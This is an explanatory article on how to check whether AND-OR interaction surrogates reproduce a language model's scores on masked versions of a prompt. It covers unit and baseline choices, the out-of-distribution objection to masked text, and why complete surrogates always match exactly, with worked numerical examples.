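# Checking whether an AND-OR surrogate reproduces a language model's scores on a single input

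## What an AND-OR surrogate is and what a check of it must show

An AND-OR surrogate is a small model that reproduces the scores a large language model gives on one prompt and on versions of that prompt with some words hidden. It consists of a constant and a list of weighted rules. Each rule names a few words and adds its weight to the score when all of them are present (an AND rule) or when at least one is (an OR rule). Researchers use them to explain why a language model favours an answer, because a person can read a list of rules but not a network with billions of parameters. Much of the work comes from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which calls the rules "interactions".

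A rule list explains the language model only if it behaves like the model, and anyone who can see the model's probabilities can test that. The tester hides some words in the input, runs the model, adds up the rules that apply, and compares the sum with the model's score, then repeats this with other words hidden. Papers in this field usually present a close match as evidence that the explanation is "faithful", but that word has at least three meanings, and the test directly addresses only one of them.

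### From an answer to a score

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To get a single number out of this, the researcher chooses an answer and puts its probability p on the log-odds scale:

v = log( p / (1 − p) )

The score is the natural log of the answer's odds. It is 0 when the answer's probability is 0.5, about 2.2 at 0.9 and about −2.2 at 0.1. This scale suits a surrogate that adds effects, because their sum can exceed 1, the maximum for a probability.

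In *Can the Inference Logic of Large Language Models be Disentangled*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) use, for example, the log-odds that the next word after "he is a green hand in painting means that he is a" is "beginner" as the score. For longer answers, *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), a study of models that predict legal verdicts, adds up the log-odds of each token given the answer's earlier tokens.

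### Masks and rules

To see how the score depends on the prompt, the researcher divides the prompt into n units. Each unit is a token, word, phrase or sentence that is kept or hidden as a whole. A mask is a choice of which units to keep, and a baseline is what replaces the hidden ones. Shen and colleagues used their model's padding token, a placeholder without meaning. In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, a study of fine-tuning, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) replace each hidden word's vector with a baseline vector meant to carry no information. Since each unit is either kept or hidden, there are 2^n masks, and the model's scores on all of them make up the score table.

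The surrogate predicts each entry of that table by addition:

h(mask) = b + (sum of the effects of the AND rules that fire) + (sum of the effects of the OR rules that fire)

Here the constant b is the model's score when every unit is masked. A rule's effect is the number it adds to the score, which can be negative. An AND rule fires when the mask keeps every unit in its set. The standard example is "green hand", which loses its idiomatic meaning if either word is masked. An OR rule fires when the mask keeps at least one unit in its set. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) uses the example "I think this movie is boring and disappointing", where either adjective is enough to make the review negative. A rule's order is the number of units in its set. For order one, AND and OR rules are the same.

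Zhang and colleagues show an AND rule on the words "laws", "of" and "motion" that adds 0.41 to a model's score for the next token "acceleration". The score is in log-odds, so the rule multiplies the token's odds by about 1.5.

### A three-word example

Suppose a prompt asks whether a film review is positive or negative, and the units are three words of the review, "dull" (1), "boring" (2) and "truly" (3). The rest of the prompt always stays in place. The score is the log-odds of the answer "negative". The numbers are invented, and the last column converts each score to a probability.

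| Units kept | Model's score | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| none | −1.0 | 27% |
| {1} dull | 1.0 | 73% |
| {2} boring | 1.0 | 73% |
| {3} truly | −0.9 | 29% |
| {1,2} dull, boring | 1.0 | 73% |
| {1,3} dull, truly | 2.1 | 89% |
| {2,3} boring, truly | 1.1 | 75% |
| {1,2,3} all three | 2.3 | 91% |

Some structure is visible by eye. "Dull" and "boring" each lift the score by 2, and together they still lift it by 2. "Truly" does almost nothing alone but adds about 1 next to "dull". A surrogate with two rules captures this:

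- constant: −1
- OR rule on {1,2}, "dull" or "boring": +2
- AND rule on {1,3}, "dull" and "truly": +1

When the mask keeps only "boring" and "truly", the OR rule fires because "boring" is present, but the AND rule does not because "dull" is missing. The surrogate predicts −1 + 2 = 1.0, and the model's score is 1.1. When all three words are present, both rules fire, and the surrogate predicts −1 + 2 + 1 = 2.0, compared with the model's 2.3. As probabilities, these two scores are 88% and 91%.

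This surrogate is shortened by leaving out every rule with a small effect. The complete surrogate keeps a rule for every subset of units and would match the model's score exactly on every mask, which a theorem guarantees for any score table. Leaving rules out causes the small errors of 0.1 and 0.3, but it makes the list short enough to read at a glance.

### Where the idea comes from

In the 1990s researchers tried to turn trained neural networks into rules that people could read. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik presented TREPAN, a program that queries a network as a black box and grows a decision tree from the outputs. They defined fidelity as the percentage of test examples that the tree and the network classify the same way, and distinguished it from accuracy, the percentage that the tree classifies correctly. On heart-disease records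 the tree had a fidelity of 94.1% and an accuracy of 81.8%. They also limited the tree to 15 internal nodes. In earlier work they had found that methods restricted to AND rules typically produced lists far too complex to understand.

Agreement on classifications is a loose standard for a surrogate that predicts scores. In the three-word example, the constant and the OR rule alone predict the correct sign of the score for all eight masks. Their fidelity is therefore 100% by Craven and Shavlik's definition, but their prediction for the full prompt is off by 1.3.

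TREPAN describes a network across all its inputs. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) explained one prediction at a time. Their method, LIME, removes words from a text at random, records the classifier's output on each version, and fits a linear model with one weight per word. Versions closer to the original text count for more in the fit, and a cap on the number of words keeps the result readable. They wanted the linear model to have "local fidelity", meaning that it matches the classifier near the input. But having only one weight per word limits what the linear model can fit. With "truly" masked, weights of 2 for "dull" and 2 for "boring" fit each word alone but predict 3.0 for the pair, where the model's score is 1.0. Ribeiro and colleagues conceded that a model may be so non-linear, even close to the input, that no linear explanation is faithful to it.

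Game theory already had a way to assign effects to groups. *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015) says the economist John Harsanyi introduced the "dividend" of a coalition in 1959, though the interaction papers usually cite *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game* (Harsanyi, 1963). A coalition's dividend is what it can earn minus the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside it, so it isolates what the members gain only by acting together. In a prompt, the units are the players, and the score above the constant takes the place of earnings. "Dull" alone scores 2.0 above the constant, "truly" alone scores 0.1 and the pair scores 3.1, so the pair's dividend is 3.1 − 2.0 − 0.1 = 1.0, which is the effect of the AND rule in the example. By convention, the empty coalition in game theory earns nothing, but a language model's score with everything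 masked is rarely zero, so the surrogate needs its constant.

Zhang's group applied the dividend to neural networks. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, reported that 10 to 100 AND rules were enough to approximate the outputs of most networks they tried. Li and Zhang added OR rules in 2023, reasoning that the best mixture of the two kinds gives a shorter list. That same year, Shen and colleagues applied the AND version to OPT-1.3b, a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, and *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) set out to prove that a few rules usually suffice for a well-trained network. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, used the method to compare 50 open models. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026)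 reports that the method usually yields 50 to 150 rules per prompt.

### Three meanings of "faithful"

Papers in this literature praise an explanation by calling it "faithful". In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) surveyed how the word is used in language processing and found that authors often failed to distinguish between different properties.

One property of a surrogate is fidelity, Jacovi and Goldberg's term for giving the same outputs as the model. Li and Zhang call a rule list faithful when the effects of the rules that fire add up to the model's score on every one of the 2^n masks. This is the strictest form of fidelity, and it concerns only scores.

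A surrogate's rules may match the model's scores, but whether they describe how the model computes those scores is a separate question, and Jacovi and Goldberg think "faithful" should refer to the second. Ren and colleagues inferred a shared method from matching scores when they wrote that their rules are guaranteed to encode "the same logic" as the network because they match it on every mask. This inference needs what Jacovi and Goldberg call the Model Assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The assumption looks too strong as a general principle. A lookup table with eight entries reproduces the eight scores of the three-word example, but this is no reason to think that the language model looks its answers up.

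Zhang's group has since qualified its claims, though not consistently. In *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (2024), Chen, Lou and colleagues wrote that a match on all masks is "still not the ultimate guarantee" of faithfulness, partly because more than one rule list can produce such a match. Qin and colleagues, at Tongji University, nonetheless treat the rules as patterns that "constitute the LLM's internal logic".

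*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines how well an open language model can stand in for another model, also gives some evidence against inferring agreement in outputs from agreement in internals, or the reverse. Among pairs from the same family, agreement in predictions rose from 0.03 on the prompts with the lowest confidence to 0.75 on those with the highest. Agreement in attention, the internal weights that govern how tokens draw on one another, stayed at about 0.96 throughout. The paper compares whole language models rather than rule lists, so the result applies only loosely to AND-OR surrogates.

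The remaining sense is plausibility, or how convincing people find the explanation. People can be convinced by a wrong explanation or doubt a correct one. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model works. They think this may be the worst case of all. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of a correct explanation that sounds absurd. They explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation for one post rested on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no bearing on religion, and it revealed that the classifier had learned quirks of its dataset.

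AND-OR rules can match a model accurately even when the reasoning they describe is bad. In an example from *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment*, Andy attacks with an axe and Bob with a shovel, yet the rules behind the verdict "assault" for Andy include the phrase "with a shovel". A lawyer would reject that reasoning. But if the surrogate matches the model's scores, the flaw is in the model, and deleting the rule to make the list look more sensible would make the surrogate less accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgment or correct answers, because an explanation method must also work when the model is wrong.

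Fidelity also doesn't measure how well the surrogate performs the underlying task. *Faithful to What?* (2025) describes linear surrogates that closely matched a neural network's outputs but predicted the data worse than the network did, and in some cases worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

A fidelity check has to show that the surrogate's sums are close to the model's scores over a stated set of masks, for a stated choice of units, baseline and answer. Closeness is a matter of degree, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's call to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful instead of judging it "faithful or not". For the three-word surrogate, the check tests whether the eight sums are close to the eight scores in the table.

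## Turning one prompt into a table of scores

Before fitting a surrogate, a researcher has to decide which parts of the prompt to hide, what to put in their place, and which number to take from the model. These decisions determine every entry in the score table. A surrogate can match a badly designed table as closely as a good one, so a close fit is no evidence that the decisions were sensible.

### Choosing the units

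Tokens are awkward units for comparing models because each model splits text differently. Llama-2-7B splits "Elements" into "Element" and "s", while Qwen3-8B keeps it as one token. Qin and colleagues therefore used whole words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for finding interactions in long inputs, used words for film reviews and sentences for questions about several Wikipedia articles.

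Computing time limits how finely a prompt can be divided, since each additional unit doubles the number of masks. Ten units give 1,024 masks and twenty give about a million. In *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment*, scoring all 1,024 masks of one legal case with a 14-billion-parameter model took 4 to 15 minutes on one A100 graphics processor. At that rate, twenty units would take between 3 and 11 days. Researchers can score a sample of masks instead, but to get the full table they have to use few units.

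They do this by merging words into phrases and by always leaving some words in place as background. In the legal study, two senior legal experts picked ten informative phrases per case, such as "with an axe" and "slightly injured", and the rest of the text stayed visible. The researchers made sure that removing all ten phrases would substantially change the verdict. Qin and colleagues treated the words of a multiple-choice question and its options as units, and the surrounding template as background.

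Both shortcuts can hide rules. Suppose someone merges "truly" and "dull" in the three-word example into one unit. Only four masks remain, and the merged unit on its own raises the score by 3.1, from −1.0 to 2.1. The table no longer has the rows needed to show that the combination of the two words contributes 1.0 of that increase.

Treating a word as background can cause a more serious error. If "dull" always stays in place, the score is 1.0 with or without "boring", so "boring" appears to have no effect. But in the full table, "boring" raises the score by 2 when "dull" is missing. An OR rule is visible only when the mask can hide all of its words, so the choice of units limits which rules anyone can find.

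### Choosing the score

Written as a formula, the legal study's score for an answer of m tokens is

v = Σ log( pₜ / (1 − pₜ) ), for t = 1 to m

where pₜ is the probability of the answer's t-th token, given the masked prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. The researcher supplies those earlier tokens, so the model only has to rate the answer and never has to produce it.

Suppose the tokens of a two-token answer have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. The score is the sum of their log-odds, 2.197 + 1.386 = 3.583. This differs from the log-odds of the whole answer, which has a probability of 0.72 and log-odds of 0.944. Each additional token adds a term to the sum, so effects measured on long and short answers are not directly comparable.

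The scored answer has to stay the same across all masks, even when the model would give a different one. In the legal study, changing a robbery victim's occupation from "a judge" to "a volunteer" changed the model's answer from "Robbery" to "Not mentioned", but the researchers kept scoring "Robbery" so that they could compare the two rule lists. Qin and colleagues always score the correct option, so when the model is wrong, their surrogate explains the model's support for an answer it did not give.

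Kang and colleagues use two other scores. For a classifier, they use the logit of one class, which is the raw number the model computes for that class before converting the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a tester who sees only probabilities cannot recover any individual logit. For generated text, they use the negative log-perplexity of the original answer, which is the average log-probability of its tokens (−0.16 in the two-token example). This average does not grow with the length of the answer, but it cannot rise above 0, so it hardly changes once the model is nearly certain.

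All of these scores need numbers that the company behind a closed model may not release. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe lack of access to logits as a common restriction for language models used through an API. If the API returns only the few most likely tokens, the table will have gaps wherever masking pushes the answer off that list.

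If the interface returns only text, the tester can run each masked prompt many times and count how often the answer appears. A hundred runs for each of 1,024 masks takes 102,400 calls, and the estimates are still noisy. When the answer's true probability is 91%, as on the full prompt in the three-word example, a hundred runs give a standard error of about 0.35 in log-odds. The shortened surrogate's error on that prompt is only 0.3, so the test could not reliably detect it. If the answer never appears in the hundred runs, its estimated log-odds are minus infinity.

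Kang and colleagues mention the alternative of measuring how similar each new output is to the original answer. This needs only text, but the surrogate then explains similarity in wording, which can change while the model's confidence in the answer stays the same.

### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is a replacement token. Kang and colleagues replaced each hidden word with a [MASK] token, so hiding "never" turns "Her acting never fails to impress" into "Her acting [MASK] fails to impress". Qin and colleagues chose a mask token for each of their 50 models.

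Deletion removes the hidden words. The remaining text sometimes reads normally, but the later words move forward and the model may split the new text into different tokens. To avoid these changes, *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) leaves the text intact and edits the attention mask, the setting that controls which tokens the model can use. The hidden token keeps its place, but no other position can use it.

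A learned baseline replaces embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. To hide a phrase, the legal study replaces the embeddings of its tokens with a fixed vector, which the researchers trained to produce the sparsest possible rules. The no-information vector of Zhang and colleagues also replaces embeddings.

The last two methods need access to the model's internals. Someone who can only send text to a closed model has to use replacement tokens, deletion or substitute words.

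The three-word example omits the baseline used to produce its table. With all three words hidden, the model gives "negative" a probability of 27%. That could be its default prediction for film reviews or its response to a review with three missing words, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

### The objection that masked prompts are damaged text

With ten units, only one of the 1,024 rows in the score table uses the prompt as written. The average mask hides five units. Language models learn from ordinary text, so the scores may largely reflect how the model handles unfamiliar, masked prompts.

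Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give the most careful version of this objection. They accept that the scores are real, because replacing words does cause the trained model's output to change. Their concern is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. On inputs unlike that data, the output also depends on the random seed and the designer's choices, because the model had no such inputs to learn from.

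They illustrate this with BERT, an older language model, fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only the mask token, which never appeared in the fine-tuning data. Every explanation would then compare a word's score with the mask token's score, which the fine-tuning data did little to determine.

The model's reaction to mask tokens can also appear as a rule in the surrogate. Suppose that in the three-word example the score falls by 0.5 whenever the prompt contains at least one mask token. Seven of the eight scores drop by 0.5, and the full prompt keeps its score of 2.3. Lowering the surrogate's constant from −1.0 to −1.5 and adding an AND rule on all three words with an effect of +0.5 accounts for this change and leaves the surrogate's errors the same. The new rule reflects only the absence of mask tokens, though it can look like evidence that the model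 combines the three words.

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, prove a related result about baselines that remove too little or add something new. They consider the function

f = w (x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3), at the input x₁ = 3, x₂ = 4

The natural baselines are 2 and 3, since setting either variable to its baseline makes the function zero. With these baselines, one AND rule with effect w explains everything. With 1 as the baseline for both variables, the same function needs a constant of 2w, effects of −4w and −3w for the single variables, and an effect of 6w for the pair. These four terms also add up to w on the full input. In general, m wrong baselines can turn one rule into as many as 2^m terms.

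Both lists fit their own score tables perfectly. A fidelity check therefore cannot detect a bad baseline, however strict it is.

### How unnatural masked text is to a model

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing tokens from the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model. They trained each model with ten random seeds on two text-classification datasets, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, and measured accuracy. Every method removed the same tokens, so differences in accuracy must come from the method. Accuracy was highest with the mask token and attention masking. For BERT on film reviews, replacing tokens with zero vectors gave accuracy up to 10.45 points lower than replacing them with mask tokens.

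Mask tokens look much worse in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024). They tested Gemma-2b, a small model that predicts the next token, as most current language models do. They altered words that an attribution method had marked as important in film-review sentences, and counted an altered sentence as unnatural if its likelihood under the model fell beyond the 99th percentile for the original sentences. The ranges below cover three attribution methods.

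| How the words were altered | Unnatural to the off-the-shelf model | Unnatural to the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Mask token | 93–99% | 0–0.5% |
| Unknown-word token | 97–100% | 0.6–1.8% |
| Attention masking | 63–81% | 0–0.1% |
| Deletion | 20–81% | 0.3–2.3% |
| Fluent rewriting by another model | 1–11% | 0.4–2.0% |

The two studies measure different things, but the difference between the models probably matters more. BERT was trained to fill in masked words, so its training included mask tokens. Next-token models like Gemma are not trained this way, which makes the mask token a doubtful choice for the models that recent AND-OR studies explain. Still, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested a single small model, and a sentence can be very unlikely without distorting the score of a particular answer.

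A shift in the model's answers is a more direct sign of distortion. Researchers call this missingness bias, and Sridhar and colleagues measure it by comparing how often a model predicts each class on masked and on intact inputs. In one example, an image classifier correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan, then switches to "healthy" when irrelevant regions are blacked out, although the tumour is still visible. They report that the bias depends strongly on how much of the input is missing. The measure is harder to interpret for text, because a prompt that has lost its evidence should produce a different answer.

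### How much the baseline changes the result

The closest tests of how effects depend on the baseline used images rather than text. Ren, Zhou and colleagues masked parts of 20 handwritten digits and 20 small photographs, then measured how much of the rules' total strength remained or newly appeared, relative to the original image (lower is better). Replacing the hidden parts with average pixel values scored 0.30 on the digits, second only to their own learned baseline, but 0.80 on the photographs, the worst of the five methods. A baseline that works well on one kind of data may do badly on another.

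*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) fitted surrogates to a model of small molecules under three baselines, using 30 molecules for each. When the baseline set every hidden feature to one, the scores varied about 30 times as much as with average values. The surrogates still recovered the effects of single parts well. Their cosine similarity to the exact values was at least 0.976, where 1 is perfect. For pairs, the similarity was about 0.87 with average values and 0.72 with ones. If text behaves similarly, rules that combine several words are most at risk from a poor baseline.

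### Replies to the objection

Ren, Zhou and colleagues reply that whether an odd-looking baseline causes odd behaviour depends on the network. They propose learning the baseline by penalising rules with few units, because they argue that wrong baselines split one large rule into many small ones. On synthetic functions with known baselines, their method found the right value for about 98% of the variables. They also tested it on images and tabular data, but not on language models.

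Learned baselines also introduce some circularity. The legal study trains its baseline to make the rules sparse, so a short rule list partly results from that training. The list would be stronger evidence that the model itself relies on few patterns if the baseline had been chosen in advance.

Hase and colleagues would change the model instead. They add a masked copy of every training example, with the same label, so that masked text becomes familiar. This made BERT up to 22.9 points more accurate on masked inputs and almost erased the differences between removal methods, but lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by 0.7 points on average. Of all the replies, this one deals most directly with unfamiliar inputs, though Hase and colleagues do not claim it removes every influence of the random seed. However, the surrogate then explains the retrained model, whereas someone auditing a deployed system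 usually wants to know about the system as it is. An auditor also cannot retrain a closed model.

Sridhar and colleagues leave the model unchanged and fit a linear adjustment to its logits, so that predictions on masked inputs agree better with predictions on intact ones. They report less bias on medical images, tables and exam questions, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the exam questions. This may do little for a rule list, because an adjustment that only rescales and shifts the log-odds multiplies every effect by the same factor and changes the constant, which leaves any spurious rule in the list. The version they recommend fits a separate adjustment for each share of masked words, which could remove such a rule, but the surrogate would then have to match the corrected scores instead of the model's own.

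Replacing words with natural alternatives avoids damaging the text. In Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's method, a second language model rewrites the chosen words, and few of the results look unnatural. However, the rewriting aims to flip the model's answer, so it adds evidence as well as removing it. Changing "dull" to "gripping" measures the difference between two opinions, but a score table needs the model's score when the text contains no opinion.

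Averaging over many plausible replacements comes closer to simulating a word's absence. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) allows the hidden token to be anything in the vocabulary and computes its importance from next-token probabilities. The method handles one position at a time, while most masks hide several units. In tests on BERT and RoBERTa by Hase and colleagues, averaging was regularly more than 10 points less accurate than the best method. Choosing replacements based on the visible words can also bring back the hidden word or one with a similar meaning. After "dull and", for example, a good model will tend to predict another negative word.

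### What a report of a fidelity check must state

Since these choices change the table, a fidelity figure means little without them. A report should give:

- **Units:** what they are, who chose them, and the exact text that stayed in place as background.
- **Score:** the formula, the exact answer, whether the model itself gave that answer, and whether the probabilities are exact or estimated from repeated runs.
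- **Baseline:** what replaced the hidden units, whether the change was to the text, the embeddings or the attention mask, and the training objective if the baseline was learned.
- **Empty prompt:** the score with every unit masked, so that readers can judge whether it is a sensible starting point.

The report also has to say which masks the error covers.

The background text needs to be quoted exactly, including capitalization. Qin and colleagues made small formatting changes to their templates and recomputed the rules. In one prompt, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" moved the effect of the rule involving "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" from 0.52 to −0.06, while the rule involving "lay" and "eggs" barely changed. In examples where the model's answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the large effects still reversed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half.

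Instability this large calls for a control. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues that researchers should compare the effect of a targeted edit with that of a harmless one, because models may react to any change in a prompt. For a score table, the tester could reformat the background, score all the masks again and measure how much the effects change. If a rule's effect is smaller than that change, the tester can conclude little about the words the rule names.

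Repeating the check with a second baseline would be just as useful, because the explanation can change while fidelity stays the same. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) found this with surrogates for models of census data. Across 250 cases, changing how the altered inputs were generated changed the surrogates' weights without a comparable change in how well they matched the model on new inputs. In a separate test, about 73% of the inputs from two common generators were physically impossible, for example with negative ages or capital gains. Burger recommends reporting fidelity, the validity of the altered inputs and the sensitivity of the explanation separately, since a combined score could hide a failure in any of them.

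## Why a complete surrogate always matches

Once the score table is finished, computing a complete surrogate takes only addition and subtraction. The result matches every score in the table, whatever the scores are, so an exact match is no evidence about how the language model works. A match is informative only if the surrogate could have failed to match, which requires leaving out some rules first. Papers that plot a close match do not always say whether any rules were left out.

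### From scores to AND effects

The effect of an AND rule is the Harsanyi dividend of its set, which is the part of the score that neither the constant nor any smaller set inside it accounts for. Let v(S) be the model's score when the mask keeps exactly the units in S, and let ∅ stand for keeping none. The effects then follow one order at a time:

- I(∅) = v(∅), the constant
- I({1}) = v({1}) − v(∅)
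- I({1,2}) = v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

In the last line v(∅) comes back with a plus sign, because subtracting the scores of both single words removes the constant twice. For larger sets the signs keep alternating:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T), over all subsets T of S

Here |S| is the number of units in S, and the subsets include ∅ and S itself. The score of S gets a plus sign, the scores of subsets one unit smaller get a minus sign, those two units smaller get a plus sign, and so on.

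Applied to the film review with the words "dull" (1), "boring" (2) and "truly" (3), the formula gives these effects:

| Set | Calculation from the score table | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| none (the constant) | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| {1} dull | 1.0 + 1.0 | 2.0 |
| {2} boring | 1.0 + 1.0 | 2.0 |
| {3} truly | −0.9 + 1.0 | 0.1 |
| {1,2} dull, boring | 1.0 − 1.0 − 1.0 − 1.0 | −2.0 |
| {1,3} dull, truly | 2.1 − 1.0 + 0.9 − 1.0 | 1.0 |
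| {2,3} boring, truly | 1.1 − 1.0 + 0.9 − 1.0 | 0.0 |
| {1,2,3} all three | 2.3 − 1.0 − 2.1 − 1.1 + 1.0 + 1.0 − 0.9 + 1.0 | 0.2 |

The AND rule for "dull" and "boring" contributes −2.0, even though both words make the review more negative, because it corrects for double counting. Each word alone raises the model's score by 2.0, but the two together raise it by only 2.0. Without the AND rule, the surrogate would add 4.0.

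On the full prompt every rule fires, and the sum is −1.0 + 2.0 + 2.0 + 0.1 − 2.0 + 1.0 + 0.0 + 0.2 = 2.3, the model's score. When the mask keeps only "dull" and "truly", three rules fire and the sum is −1.0 + 2.0 + 0.1 + 1.0 = 2.1, the model's score on the masked prompt.

### Why the effects add up

Computing the effects from the smallest set to the largest shows why the surrogate always matches. Each new rule corrects the prediction for its own set and leaves the predictions for smaller sets unchanged, because it does not fire on them. For example, before the last step, the constant and the first six rules predict 2.1 for the full prompt. The model's score is 2.3, so the rule on all three words has an effect of 0.2. If the score had been 9.9, the effect would have been 7.8, and the match would have been just as exact.

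*Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment*, which studies legal verdicts, and Zhang and colleagues' study of fine-tuning both prove the result directly from the formula. They show that for any mask M, the effects of all subsets of M, including the constant, add up to v(M).

1. Replace each effect in the sum by its formula. The total now contains the score v(T) of every subset T of M, usually several times and with different signs.
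2. Pick one subset T and count how often its score appears. It appears once for every set S that contains T and lies inside M. Such a set consists of T plus k of the d units that M has in addition to T. There are C(d,k) ways to choose those k units, and each gives v(T) the sign (−1)^k.
3. The total weight of v(T) is therefore C(d,0) − C(d,1) + C(d,2) − … ± C(d,d). By the binomial theorem this equals (1 − 1)^d, which is 0 whenever d is at least 1.
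4. The only subset with d = 0 is M itself, and its weight is 1. Everything else cancels, leaving v(M).

On the full prompt, for example, the score of "dull" alone cancels out. It is added in the effect of {1}, subtracted in the effects of {1,2} and {1,3}, and added again in the effect of {1,2,3}, so its total weight is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0.

### OR rules and the split

The effect of an OR rule has a similar formula:

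I_or(S) = − Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(N \ T), over all subsets T of S

N is the set of all units, so N \ T is the mask that hides the units in T and keeps the others. Unlike the AND formula, this formula uses the scores from hiding T instead of those from keeping only T, and it has a minus sign in front.

Both differences come from exchanging "kept" and "masked". An OR rule on "dull" and "boring" fails to fire only when the mask hides both words. So adding 2 when either word is present is the same as always adding 2 and then subtracting 2 when both are hidden. The subtraction is an AND rule with an effect of −2 that fires when every word in its set is masked. In an appendix, the legal study makes this exact by treating the fully masked prompt as the original and the original as its masked version. An OR effect is then an AND effect with the opposite sign, so the proof for AND rules also applies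 to OR rules.

To use both kinds of rule, the researcher splits each score into an AND part and an OR part, then computes the AND effects from the first and the OR effects from the second. Each set of effects adds up to its own part, and the two parts add up to the score, so the total matches the score for any split, even a random one. Chen and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper on rules that several models share that the match holds even if the search for a good split stops before finding the best one.

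In the film-review example, suppose the OR part is 2 for every mask that keeps "dull" or "boring" and 0 for the others, and the AND part is the rest of the score. The OR formula gives a single effect of 2.0 on {1,2}. The AND formula gives 0.1 on {3}, 1.0 on {1,3} and 0.2 on {1,2,3}, with zeros elsewhere apart from the constant. Together, these effects form the complete surrogate. The two-rule surrogate leaves out the effects of 0.1 and 0.2. Both of the missing rules fire on the full prompt, so the two-rule surrogate is 0.3 too low there.

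### What an exact match tests

No step of the proof depends on the language model, or on there being a model at all. Suppose the eight scores came from rolling a die:

| Units kept | Roll | AND effect |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 3 |
| {1} | 6 | 3 |
| {2} | 1 | −2 |
| {3} | 4 | 1 |
| {1,2} | 2 | −2 |
| {1,3} | 5 | −2 |
| {2,3} | 6 | 4 |
| {1,2,3} | 1 | −4 |

The effects add up to 1 on the full prompt, the same as the last roll, and they also match the other seven rolls. Someone who didn't know where the numbers came from might conclude that "boring" and "truly" strongly reinforce each other, with an effect of 4.

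The theorem that Zhang's group calls the "universal matching property" is an identity, so it holds for any system, although the name makes it sound specific to language models. The effects are the score table written in another form, and each can be computed exactly from the other.

A complete surrogate can match every score because it has at least as many adjustable numbers as there are scores. With AND rules alone, a prompt of n units has 2^n scores, and the surrogate has 2^n adjustable numbers, made up of the constant and one effect for every non-empty set of units. A straight line can always pass through two points for the same reason, since it has two adjustable numbers. Adding OR rules roughly doubles the number of effects. A legal case split into ten phrases has 1,024 scores and, by the legal study's count, 2,048 AND and OR effects.

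A complete surrogate can match the scores exactly even when its effects are mostly noise. Chen and colleagues prove that if each score contains independent random noise with variance σ², the noise in the effect of a rule on k units has variance 2^k · σ², because the formula combines 2^k noisy scores. With a standard deviation of 0.1 in each score, the noise in the effect of a rule on ten units has a standard deviation of 3.2, which is almost as large as the difference between the empty and the full prompt in the film-review example. The surrogate still reproduces the noisy scores exactly because the errors in the effects cancel when the effects are added, just as the scores do.

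The test can still catch mistakes in the calculation, such as a wrong sign in the code or scores stored under the wrong masks. If the tester runs the model again for the comparison, a mismatch could also mean that the model's scores vary between runs. It makes sense to check for these problems before interpreting any rules, but passing the test is a reason to trust the software rather than the explanation.

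A complete surrogate also doesn't predict the model's scores in the usual sense, though papers often write that it "predicts" them. The researcher has already used the score on every masked prompt to compute the effects. In the die example, the first seven rolls put no limit on what the eighth could be, and the surrogate matches the eighth only because that roll was used to compute the effects.

### The published matching plots

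Whether a published match is evidence therefore depends on whether the researchers dropped any rules before making the comparison.

Zhang and colleagues ran the most varied of these tests. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Reddit comments labelled with emotions, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on legal questions, and Gemma-3-4B-it on general instructions. For each selected input they computed the scores of the language model and of the surrogate on all masks. They then pooled the masks from all inputs, sorted them from the highest to the lowest model score, and plotted the surrogate's scores at the same positions. The two curves nearly coincide. They also drew a histogram of the error

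ε = ( h(mask) − v(mask) ) / | v(full prompt) − v(∅) |

which expresses each miss as a share of the distance between the full and the empty prompt. They report errors concentrated around zero, without giving an average or a maximum.

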